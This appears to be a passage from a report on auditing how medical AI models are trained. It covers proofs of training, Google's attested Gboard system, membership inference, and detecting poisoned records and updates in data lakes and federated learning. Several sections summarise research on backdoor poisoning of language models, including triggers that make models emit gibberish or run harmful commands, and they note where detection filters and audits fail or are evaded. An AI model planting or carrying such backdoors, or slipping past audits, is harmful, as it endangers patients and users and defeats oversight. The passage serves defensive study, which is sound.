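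The hospital can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about the committed data is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the technique to models built from decision trees, sets out what a proof of training should guarantee. An honest trainer must be able to produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated training program produces the committed model. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

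To make such a proof, software rewrites the training program as an enormous set of equations, which the checker can verify without working through them all. In many systems, the prover encodes its calculations as polynomials, and the checker asks for their values at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point chosen at random from billions, they are almost certainly the same line. Likewise, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the random checks will almost certainly catch an error anywhere in the calculation.

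The proof is quick to check but extremely slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers that can be 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one training step on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor only because the software processes one layer at a time. Proving one step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take one processor two to four weeks.

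Those figures are for LoRA, a low-compute form of training that freezes a finished model's parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Proving full training takes more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

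*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses LoRA to prove an entire fine-tuning run. Before training, the trainer commits to every example, its source and licence, and the code that prepared it. The trainer also publishes a hash of a manifest listing the permitted sources, the training settings and any quotas, such as a 5% limit on medical examples. Each training step has a proof that its examples belong to the committed dataset and that the program updated the model as declared. The steps are chained so that the trainer cannot skip or insert any, and software folds all the proofs into one.

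Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove on a server with two to four large graphics processors, depending on how many parameters were being trained. For 10,000 steps, that comes to two to four days. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. The model became 2% to 3% worse at predicting text on the standard measure, because the proofs require rounded arithmetic. When Akgül and colleagues changed the training settings partway through as a test, the proofs failed, as intended. Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, which makes it hard to tell how proving time would grow for a larger one.

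This method would catch the operator who secretly adds 5,000 records from an eleventh hospital, because the extra records are not in the commitment and the proof would fail. But the operator could add the records before committing to the dataset and label them as permitted. The proof would then be valid, since it checks the labels but not whether they are true.

For federated projects, Akgül and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the proofs. In their simulation of 200 clients, checking 10% of the clients' steps detected tampering within two rounds more than 99% of the time. This detection rate is far higher than the one for hospital visits because the tampering happens more often. Checking 10% of steps misses a single altered step nine times out of ten, and at least 44 steps must be altered for the chance of detection to reach 99%. The result therefore applies to persistent tampering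 and is little guide to the chance of catching a client that cheats once.

An overseer may also have new questions after a proof is finished, such as whether the dataset included any patients who have since withdrawn. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that can answer such questions. The trainer first commits to the data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data, and the trainer has to prove that the answer is correct. An overseer could submit a list of withdrawn patients' codes and ask how many were in the dataset, without seeing anybody's record.

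### PoCoFL

In *PoCoFL*, George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) designed a system specifically for federated learning. It avoids the work of proving all the training by proving only that each contribution meets rules the participants agreed on beforehand. In the basic version, a hospital commits to its dataset and its update, then proves that the updated model's error on the committed data is below an agreed limit. It also proves how many records the dataset contains, which ordinary federated averaging does not verify. The server proves that it included every recorded contribution exactly once and with the right weight.

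George and colleagues deliberately do not require the hospital to prove that it trained the model in any particular way. Even so, a client needs about 80 seconds to produce a proof in the basic version. More demanding rules, one of which limits how much the model may forget of its earlier tasks, raise this to as much as 640 seconds. Checking a client's proof takes less than four seconds. The fastest version takes a client 2.5 seconds, but it proves only that an encrypted update has the right form and is not too large.

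George and colleagues timed the proofs at a tiny scale, with five clients over five rounds on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the basic version, each client's proof covered four images. A hospital in the dosing project would have to cover 10,000 records. The proving time need not rise in proportion, but nobody has shown that a proof of this kind is practical at that size. In a separate test without proofs, the researchers simulated 100 clients and had 20% of them submit useless models in two of the rounds. Enforcing the error limit raised final accuracy from 33.1% to 49.4%.

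The hospital with the 50 false doses could pass this check easily. The rule measures the model's error on the hospital's own committed data, and a model that has learned the false doses fits those data well.

### What a proof leaves open

George and colleagues state that a proof does not show that the committed data are genuine or representative. It also does not show that there was permission to use them. A hospital can commit to the record of the patient who withdrew, train on it exactly as agreed and prove that it did so. A proof also would not have settled whether Foresight counted as Covid-19 research.

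Proofs and visits are therefore more useful together. George and colleagues suggest that each client register a commitment to its dataset when it joins. An auditor who later visits the hospital could recompute the commitment from the records there, using the hospital's secret random number. If the result matches the registered commitment, every proof the hospital has submitted refers to the records she is inspecting. She still has to judge whether the doses are right and the patients consented, but she no longer has to question whether the hospital trained on different data.

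The server can also cheat by leaving out a contribution before it reaches the official record. PoCoFL does not detect this, and George and colleagues propose adding a public log. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) builds one on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. Before each round, a client pays a deposit to reserve a place. It then publishes a fingerprint of its update, and the coordinator publishes the new model and a list of the updates that went into it. Anyone can replay these entries to check whether the coordinator ignored an update submitted on time.

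In a test with 200 clients and 12 rounds, again on handwritten digits, the ledger recorded 5,026 transactions and had no effect on how well the model learned. But the ledger contains no evidence about the clients' data and does not prevent poisoning. The coordinator still combines and scores the updates, and auditors can recompute the scores only if the coordinator has published or committed to the test that produced them.

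### Google's attested system for Gboard

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), the hardware-protected areas that can prove which program they are running, avoid most of the cost of cryptographic proofs. When Akgül and colleagues ran their training software's front end inside one, it added only 3% to 6% to the running time. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described how Google now uses TEEs to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, which suggests and corrects words as people type. The process works like this:

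1. A team at Google writes the training program. An access policy contains the program's full text, along with hashes of the software that will run it, and Google publishes the policy in a public log.
2. A phone requests an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. Before using the key, the phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them to Google.
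4. When training is due to start, a TEE on a server asks the key service for the decryption key. The service compares the machine's firmware, operating system and software with the values in the policy, and releases the key only if they match.
5. The TEE decrypts the data and runs the program, sharing the work with other TEEs after checking them too. It releases model versions to which the program has added random noise.

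The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one phone's data can affect the results. Google's staff might try to weaken this guarantee by running the same round repeatedly and averaging out the noise. To prevent this, the key service tracks the training's progress. If a run that publishes a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can restart from round 200 or later, but not earlier. The keys also expire, for example after 30 days, although Google describes the expiry as a best effort.

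In Google's previous system, which trained on the phones, a determined owner could inspect the phone's software but could not check what the server did. Now anyone can read the log and find every program that may ever process the uploads. An outside expert can read the training program, confirm that it adds enough noise, rebuild the software from its published source code and compare the hashes. This would help an auditor of the ten hospitals, because it replaces the operator's account of which program ran with evidence from the hardware.

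The data remain hidden from everyone, including Google, so no overseer can look for a particular message, check whether people typed the text themselves or search for planted phrases. Google can also load settings while the program is running and load private code that transforms each user's data, and it does not have to log either. An auditor can establish from the public program that such code does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but she cannot tell what it does to the data, such as whether it discards certain kinds of text.

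Google's staff can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents. An overseer might want this kind of provenance record to establish whether a given phone contributed to a model. Daly and colleagues would like to hide it, because the privacy guarantee would be stronger if nobody knew which phones took part in which round.

The system already works on a large scale, at least in number of people. For a Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, whereas the old system had taken 38 days to train a comparable model and reached 8.5 million phones. The models are small, however, with at most 10 million parameters. Larger ones would probably need TEEs on graphics processors.

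These protections also depend on the hardware. Researchers have found ways to infer what a TEE is doing, for example from patterns in its memory use, and anyone who relies on attestation has to trust AMD or Intel. A hardware flaw would matter more than in the old system because raw training data now reach Google's servers, though only in encrypted form.

Gboard's training has become centralised in location. The phones' data sit in one company's data centres, as in a data lake, and the whole calculation happens there. Yet outsiders can verify more about it than they could when the data stayed on the phones. Daly and colleagues still call it federated learning because their definition depends on control, not location. The ten hospitals could do the same by uploading encrypted records to a shared TEE with a published policy. An overseer who knew only whether the records had left the hospitals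 would know very little about how far anyone could check the training.

### Testing the finished model from outside

When overseers get no cooperation (no visit, proof or attestation), they can still test the model using membership inference. This method works because models tend to make smaller errors on their training examples than on new ones. The tester measures the model's error on a record and adjusts for the record's difficulty, often by comparing the error with a second model's. If the adjusted error is unusually small, the tester concludes that the record was in the training data.

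Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose that 1,000 patients have withdrawn their consent and the hospitals still trained on the records of ten of them. A test that detects 60% of the records used and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag six patients correctly and about 50 incorrectly, so only about one in nine flagged patients would have a genuine complaint. The overseer could use the result to decide which hospital to visit, but not as grounds for accusing anybody.

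A trainer who wants to avoid detection can make the test fail altogether. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,000 real patient-doctor conversations from an online clinic. They imagined a trainer who had taken the conversations without permission and claimed to have used ones written by ChatGPT. The trainer tried to hide this in three ways: using only part of the clinic's data so that the clinic could not tell which records to test, paraphrasing the conversations, and training a second model to imitate the first.

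A standard membership test gave reversed results in all three cases. A lower score is supposed to indicate training data, but after paraphrasing, the clinic's real conversations, which the trainer had used, scored 0.411 on average, while the artificial ones, which the trainer had not used, scored 0.115. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the artificial conversations, which makes them easy for any language model to predict.

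Federated learning affects the test in both directions. Membership inference works better against sites with little data, according to Hatherley and colleagues, so it would be most revealing about the smallest hospitals. AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor accordingly treat it as a threat to privacy, and the defences against it blunt the auditor's version too. Google's best new English model has a privacy budget, written ρ, of 0.215, where a lower number means stronger protection. With the bell-curve noise that Google adds, even the best possible test can detect at most this share of the phones that contributed:

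Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √(2ρ))

Here α is the share of false alarms that the tester will accept, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 1%, the formula gives about 5%. An overseer therefore has to choose between a strong guarantee of this kind and a reliable outside test for individual contributors, because the guarantee, by definition, makes such a test unreliable.

Huang and colleagues propose looking for traces of a whole collection instead of single records. Their method has the model generate a sample of text, starting from what it is already likely to produce, so that the tester's questions do not bias the result. It then measures how closely the sample resembles the owner's data in meaning and word choice, compared with similar data from elsewhere. For example, the clinic's conversations used the words "query" and "ChatDoctor" unusually often, and these remained among the model's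 most distinctive words after all three cover-up attempts. The tester only needs to be able to send the model questions, and in medical and legal tests the method identified the source more reliably than earlier techniques.

This would suit the eleventh hospital, which suspects that somebody trained a chatbot on its doctors' letters. It would not help the patient who withdrew, because one record does not recognisably change a model's style. It would not work on the dosing model, because that model produces a number, not text. Two hospitals that use the same letter templates might also have fingerprints too similar to tell apart.

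Huang and colleagues also warn that the same signal can help an attacker extract private data from a model or work out what kind of patients it learned from. Liang and colleagues offer a way to limit what an auditor sees. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses a text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. The trainer then proves how large the model's error on that text is without revealing the parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main parts of this calculation on a short text took 131 seconds. The auditor can be sure that the error came from the committed model, but still has to decide whether a low error means that the model trained on the text or that the text was easy to predict.

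## Finding poisoned records when the data can be inspected

The operator can open the dosing project's 50 false records if they are stored in a data lake, and the data steward, who looks after the hospital's records, can open them if they are stored at the affected hospital. Either of them still has to work out which records are false.

### Poisoning and honest mistakes

Hospital records contain many accidental errors. A nurse types 50 mg instead of 5.0 mg, or a doctor picks the wrong diagnosis from a menu. Researchers call these errors label noise when they affect the answer the model is supposed to learn, which here is the dose. Bias is more systematic. If a hospital has undertreated older women's pain for years, its records may be accurate, but a model trained on them will still learn to undertreat older women. Poisoning differs from both because it is deliberate.

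A single record rarely shows whether an error was deliberate. A dose recorded as 15 mg for a patient who received 5 mg looks the same whether a nurse mistyped it or a saboteur entered it. Fifty such errors are more suspicious, especially if they all concern one kind of patient, but a faulty software update can also cause them. Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the records, such as which account made the changes, when, and what the account's owner says about them.

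Some poisoned records have the right label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change labels, attacks that change the inputs but leave the labels correct, and attacks that change both. If an attacker slightly alters a scan correctly labelled "tumour", a checker who compares the label with the laboratory report will find that they match and may never notice the change to the image. Testing the finished model may also miss the poisoning. Ordinary tests will detect an attack that makes a model worse at everything, but they will miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger) unless a test happens to include the trigger.

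The damage can also be mistaken for bias. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe a hypothetical case in which a model that reads scans misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Doctors already know of disparities like this, so nobody is alarmed, and it takes years to find the 250 planted images among a million. They point out that hospitals' quality checks look for mislabelling and technical faults, which a carefully made poisoned sample does not have. They estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, but this figure is expert judgement, since none of their eight scenarios is a real incident.

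An overseer can often act before knowing whether false records were deliberate. Fifty false doses have the same effect on the model whether they were mistakes or sabotage, so the overseer should remove them from the training set. If they were sabotage, the overseer also has to distrust everything else from the same account.

### How little poison is enough

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on language models that answer medical questions. They had an AI write false medical articles and mixed them into the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Replacing this 0.001% of the training data increased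 harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that poisoning did not change the model's scores on standard benchmarks. The researchers had not expected the benchmarks to miss the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where they work. The rise in harmful answers was modest, but they appeared without a trigger, so a doctor who read enough answers could have noticed them. A developer who looked only at the benchmark scores would have released the model.

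Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares the medical claims in the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It flags claims that have no match in the graph. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this share with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check works with any model and needs no access to the training data, so it is as useful to a federated project as to a data lake. It can stop a false answer from reaching a patient, but the overseer still has to find out where the answer came from.

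A larger experiment followed in October 2025, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 created a working backdoor at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

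Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour, running a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them further on clean data. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. On general ability tests, poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

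Smaller amounts had much less effect. With the weaker trigger, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. The lower amount was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about as much effect as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000. Whether the number or the share matters more seems to vary with the behaviour and the method, so Abtahi and colleagues go too far when they write that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples rather than their proportion.

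Nobody has run these experiments on anything like the dosing model, so 50 false records might be too few to affect it or more than enough. But the hospitals cannot assume that 99,950 good records will prevent the false ones from having an effect.

### The odds of finding 50 records by hand

Suppose an inspector has time to check 1,000 records and recognises every false dose she sees. If she picks them at random from the pooled 100,000, she has a 99% chance of missing any given false record and about a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing all 50. If a steward at each hospital checks 100 records instead, the result is practically the same, because the steward at the affected hospital also checks 1% of the records there.

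| How the 1,000 checks are spread | Chance of missing all 50 false records |
|---|---|
| At random across the pool | 60.5% |
| 100 at each hospital | 60.4% |
| All at the affected hospital | 0.5% |
| All at one hospital picked at random | 90.1% |

Concentrating on the affected hospital works so well because false records are ten times as common there as in the pool. But the inspector needs a reason to choose that hospital, because a guess would be wrong nine times out of ten. Without a lead, she would have to check about 5,800 pooled records for a 95% chance of finding at least one false dose. At ten minutes a record, that would take almost 1,000 hours.

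These figures assume she can tell a false dose from a true one. An analyst at the data lake sees a patient's age, weight, kidney function and dose, and 15 mg may look plausible. If she recognises only one false dose in ten, her chance of missing them all in a random sample of 1,000 records rises from 60.5% to 95%. A pharmacist at the hospital can compare the record with what the pharmacy dispensed and may recognise nearly all of them. Ten pharmacists who check 100 records each would then be far more likely to find a false dose than one analyst who checks 1,000 records from the whole lake.

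Pooling does help when the analyst compares hospitals instead of reading records one by one. Say each hospital treats about 100 patients over 80 with weak kidneys, and all the false doses are in this group's records. At nine hospitals, the records show almost everyone in the group taking 5 mg a day, but at the tenth they show half taking 15 mg. The analyst can see this difference in one small table. The steward at the tenth hospital, who sees only her own patients' records, might take it for one consultant's habit. But she can ask the consultant, who may quickly tell her that nobody there prescribes 15 mg.

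Inspecting the records helps an overseer little unless they can compare sources or know how the data was produced. The ten hospitals could get some of the benefit of pooling by exchanging the table without sharing the records, provided that someone thinks to make the table and its groups are large enough not to identify anyone. A data lake operator may hold all the records and never make the comparison. Abtahi and colleagues write that American and European privacy law allows analysis across patients for security purposes under certain conditions, but that most institutions avoid large-scale analysis of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

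*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) calls a comprehensive expert review of a language model's training data impractical and prohibitively expensive, so software has to do most of the searching for poisoned records.

### Checking origins and searching for copies

To check provenance, the lake operator can compare each record with the hospital's original. A mismatch means that something changed after the hospital sent the record, and the operator may then be able to find the step in the lineage log. If the original is false too, the hospital's system may show, for example, that one account edited 50 doses on a Sunday night for patients its owner was not treating. According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), central training makes such evidence easier to assemble because the dataset's history, the training logs and control of the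 whole process can be in one place.

Provenance is most useful when poisoned records are hard to recognise from their content. Hu and colleagues recommend using it for web text, because an attack needs so little poison that a content filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Developers can prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous pages. But if an insider's job is to enter records, the provenance of their false records will look normal. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators among the people who could add false data without breaking into any system.

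Duplicate detection relies on attackers copying an invented patient because inventing many different ones is more work. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. To find near-copies, software counts how many values or phrases two records share and flags pairs above some limit. Many flagged pairs will be innocent, for example because one patient attended two hospitals or doctors used the same letter template. Pooling the records helps, since no single hospital's steward can see that the same invented patient appears at four hospitals. The method is weaker against an attacker who uses a language model to write every document differently, as Hu and colleagues did.

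### Searching for outliers

Outlier detection looks for records that differ from the rest. A simple version compares each patient's dose with the doses of similar patients. More elaborate methods train a model on the suspect data and examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a record. *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes activation analysis, which looks for records whose activations differ from those of clean records. If the model has learned to recognise a trigger, it may process poisoned scans labelled "benign" differently from genuinely benign ones, so that their activations form a separate cluster.

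The other method, spectral signatures, gives each record a score:

score = ((h − m) · v)²

Here h is the record's list of internal numbers, m is the average list for all records with the same label, and v is the direction in which those lists vary most. Poisoned records that share a trigger tend to lie far from m in the same direction, so they get high scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring records and trains the model again. But to decide how many to remove, the developer may need to know roughly what share of the data is poisoned, or which label the attacker was targeting. An overseer who is still trying to establish whether there was an attack does not have this information.

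One of the best recent detection rates comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for training sets that combine several kinds of data, such as pictures with text. The filter found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 poisoned datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Three older filters found between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poisoned examples.

If a filter did equally well on the pooled hospital records, it would flag 49 of the 50 false ones and about 5,400 good ones. Only about one flagged record in 110 would be poisoned. The filter would still be useful, because pharmacists could review about 5,400 records but not 100,000. Deleting all the flagged records without review would be risky, because many of the good ones would belong to unusual patients, such as very small adults or people with failing kidneys, for whom the right dose is hardest to predict.

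How well detection works depends heavily on the attack. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, one that looks for unusual word frequencies and one that uses a language model to review the examples. Both caught 100% of the poisoned examples in an older attack that used an odd trigger word. The researchers then tried a subtler attack, which uses ordinary-looking examples to give a model a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion. Neither filter caught more than 6% of these examples, even when adapted to the attack, and both flagged clean data about as often. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, applied to numerical summaries of the examples, did not stop the attack either.

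By default, every example in those datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for a bad record to stand out from. A hospital with 50 false records in 10,000 is in a better position because most of its records are clean. The result applies more closely to a supplier whose whole contribution is suspect. In that case, an overseer would do better to compare the contribution with other suppliers' data, check its origin and test the finished model.

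Testing the model only partly worked for Draganov and colleagues. They asked a poisoned model directly about its preferences and used a second model to judge the answers. The second model flagged the poisoned model's answers every time, but it also flagged 30% of the clean model's answers. Direct questions worked much less well when the poisoned model showed the attitude only after a trigger.

### Training again without a suspect source

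If an overseer suspects one hospital, they can have the model retrained without its records. If the full model recommends 15 mg for a certain patient, and the version trained on the other nine hospitals recommends 5 mg, the excluded hospital's data probably caused the difference. If the overseer has no particular suspect, the operator can retrain the model ten times, leaving out a different hospital each time. If one training run takes 20 hours, this takes 200 hours of computing. Retraining that many times is practical for a small model but not for a large language model. Methods that estimate the influence of training data can make some of these runs unnecessary.

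This test needs an example of the bad behaviour, which the overseer has here because the model has already recommended a dangerous dose. Before release, she might have compared all ten versions on ordinary patients and seen no difference, because none of those patients had the feature that triggers the dangerous dose. A difference between versions also does not prove poisoning, since the excluded hospital may treat sicker people.

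Abtahi and colleagues suggest a less expensive comparison, in which doctors review the cases where the current model disagrees with its earlier versions or with models from other suppliers. They describe this proposal as untested, and it would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned data.

Once the overseer knows which records are bad, retraining from the beginning without them is also the surest way to remove their effect. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but in the strongest case reported by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Leaving out the whole hospital, rather than deleting only the 50 bad records, also discards 9,950 good ones. If that hospital has the region's only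 kidney clinic, the new model may be worse for kidney patients than the poisoned one was.

### Poisoning inside a trusted research environment

A TRE blocks some routes for poisoning. Staff prepare the data, so nobody can add a false document by posting it on the web, and a researcher with read-only access cannot change the source records for other users. But staff do not usually check doses against the pharmacy's records, so 50 false doses already in a hospital's system will enter the TRE along with the true ones.

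Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* also lets researchers import trained models after a review. To save time, a research team might import a public medical model and fine-tune it on the patients' records. If someone has poisoned the public model, the backdoor comes in with it, and the experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that later training on clean data may not remove it.

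Reviews of incoming files mostly check for dangers other than backdoors. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* says staff check for viruses or other malicious intent and must be satisfied that any incoming data are allowed to be there. Our Future Health's *Importing and Exporting Files Through the Airlock* describes a review of every file imported or exported, partly to prevent re-identification. A backdoor consists of slightly different values among a model's millions of parameters, rather than the harmful program code that a virus scanner looks for.

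The available tests for imported models are narrow. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes one for models that summarise text, for use when the user has the model but no access to its training data. The tester makes small changes to a document's opening sentences and measures how much the summary deteriorates. Poisoned models rely too heavily on the opening, so their summaries deteriorate more. A TRE would need different tests for a model that reads scans or recommends doses.

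UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running population studies, avoids the problem with a May 2026 policy that forbids anyone to bring in a trained or partly trained model, its parameters or related training materials. The ban closes this route completely, but it also rules out research that depends on a large existing model, since few teams could train one from scratch inside a TRE. UK LLC expects to relax the rule as people understand the risks better.

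Output checking is unlikely to catch poisoning that the import review missed. Staff look for personal data, and *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* notes that they typically have no experience with outputs they cannot check by hand. Even a perfect check for personal data would pass a backdoored model that reveals nothing about any patient. Genomics England and UK LLC currently don't let trained models out, so a poisoned model cannot recommend doses in a clinic, although researchers may still publish wrong findings based on its output.

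## Finding poisoned updates in federated learning

When the ten hospitals train their dosing model by federated learning, the server receives ten updates in each round and no patient records, so the people running it cannot look for the 50 false doses. They can only judge whether an update looks like the result of honest training on good data. Even a small model's update is a list of thousands of numbers that mean little on their own, so the server usually compares the updates with one another or with an update it has computed itself.

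### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

In data poisoning, a client runs the agreed training program on false records. In model poisoning, someone who controls the client's computer changes the training or the update, and may not need any false records. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that model poisoning mostly aims to make the model worse at everything, whereas data poisoning usually has a specific aim, such as planting a backdoor.

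A manipulated update can contain any numbers, including very large ones. False records affect the model only through ordinary training, so the update they produce tends to look more normal. The affected hospital has 9,950 good records and 50 false ones, so its update will probably be close to the one it would have sent without the false records.

Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that make malicious updates harder to detect by keeping each one within the normal spread of the honest updates. Each round does only a little damage, but the damage can add up because training may take hundreds of rounds.

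### Limiting the effect of an outlier

Suppose five hospitals send the values 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 2.00 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.484, about four times the highest of the first four values. The hospital that sent 2.00 could have moved the mean to any value by sending a different number. The median, or middle value, is 0.11, and it would still be 0.11 if that hospital had sent 2,000.

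Replacing the mean with a rule that outliers cannot easily move is called robust aggregation. Besides the median, common rules include:

- **Trimmed mean:** the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.11 here.
- **Norm clipping:** the server shrinks any update above a size limit. With a limit of 0.20, the average is 0.124.
- **Krum:** the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. If it allows for one attacker among the five, it counts two neighbours. The values 0.10 and 0.11 tie with a score of 0.0002, while 2.00 scores about 7.1. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.
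- **FLTrust:** the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own. It gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as its own update, ignores those that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the same size.

Most of these rules fail if attackers are in the majority. If three of the five hospitals had sent 2.00, the median would be 2.00. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but somebody has to supply its clean data. For the dosing model, this might mean a few hundred records that pharmacists have checked and the server's operator is allowed to hold, so the project would still need a small central dataset.

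Robust aggregation also doesn't always help an overseer find the attacker. Krum scores every update, so the overseer knows which hospital to ask about. The median limits the damage but doesn't show which hospital caused it. Some damage remains, because the median of the four lower values alone is 0.105, and the fifth hospital's value raises it to 0.11.

### An honest hospital with unusual patients

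Suppose the hospital that sent 2.00 is honest. The parameter controls how sharply the model lowers the dose when a patient's kidneys are failing. Four general hospitals treat few such patients, so their records barely change the parameter. The fifth has a large kidney clinic, and its records show that the dose must fall steeply.

With the median, the model learns almost nothing from the fifth hospital in that round. If the same thing happens in every round, the finished model will recommend too much of the drug to patients with failing kidneys. The ordinary mean would have moved the parameter a good part of the way. The server cannot tell this hospital from an attacker by the number alone, because both sent 2.00.

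In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) divided a public collection of skin-lesion photographs among 15 simulated clients, largely according to the equipment that took the pictures. Their detection method flagged some honest clients whose images were very different from the others. Removing these clients along with the attackers sometimes produced a better model than removing only the attackers.

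Xhemrishi and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it did improve the overall score. But that score averages results over lesion types, not over clients, so it cannot show whether the model became worse for patients like those at the excluded sites. In the dosing project, the overseer could ask the fifth hospital to test two versions of the model on its own kidney patients, one trained with the hospital's updates and one without. If the version trained without them recommends overdoses, excluding the hospital was a mistake.

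### What secure aggregation hides

All these rules need the individual updates, or at least some comparison between them. Secure aggregation, the cryptographic method that protects each client's update, gives the server only the sum. In the example, the server receives 2.42 and can divide it by five to get a mean of 0.484, but it would receive the same total if every hospital had sent 0.484. It cannot compute the median, and if its operators suspect a problem, they cannot tell which hospital to call.

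Turning off secure aggregation would solve this problem, but the server could then examine each update for information about patients. Researchers have looked for ways to reveal only enough about each update to detect poisoning.

### Testing groups of hospitals

Xhemrishi and colleagues borrow an idea from medical testing, in which a laboratory mixes several people's samples and runs one test on the mixture. Their method, FedGT, puts clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group. Call the five hospitals A to E, in the order of their values:

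| Group | Sum the server sees |
|---|---|
| A, B, E | 2.19 |
| C, D, E | 2.23 |
| B, C, D | 0.33 |

The third group looks normal, which clears B, C and D. Since C and D are cleared, E must have caused the second group's high sum. E also explains the first group's high sum, so there is no reason to suspect A.

Because the sums overlap, the server can learn more than it could from each sum separately. If it subtracts the third sum from the second, C and D cancel out, leaving 1.90, the difference between E's update and B's. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore measure privacy by the smallest number of clients in any combination the server can calculate. In this example that number is two, which is poor protection.

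The main experiments used 15 clients, arranged in eight overlapping groups of four so that no combination contained fewer than four clients. The server tested each group's combined model on 100 images of its own, then worked out which clients were most likely to be malicious, allowing for some wrong test results. It did this in only one round, which needed about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation.

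In one test, five of the 15 clients had labelled pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. One version of FedGT, which excludes only as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, reduced this to 18.32%. A stricter version reduced it to 5.32% but wrongly excluded more honest clients. On the skin photographs, the stricter version removed so many clients that the model performed worse.

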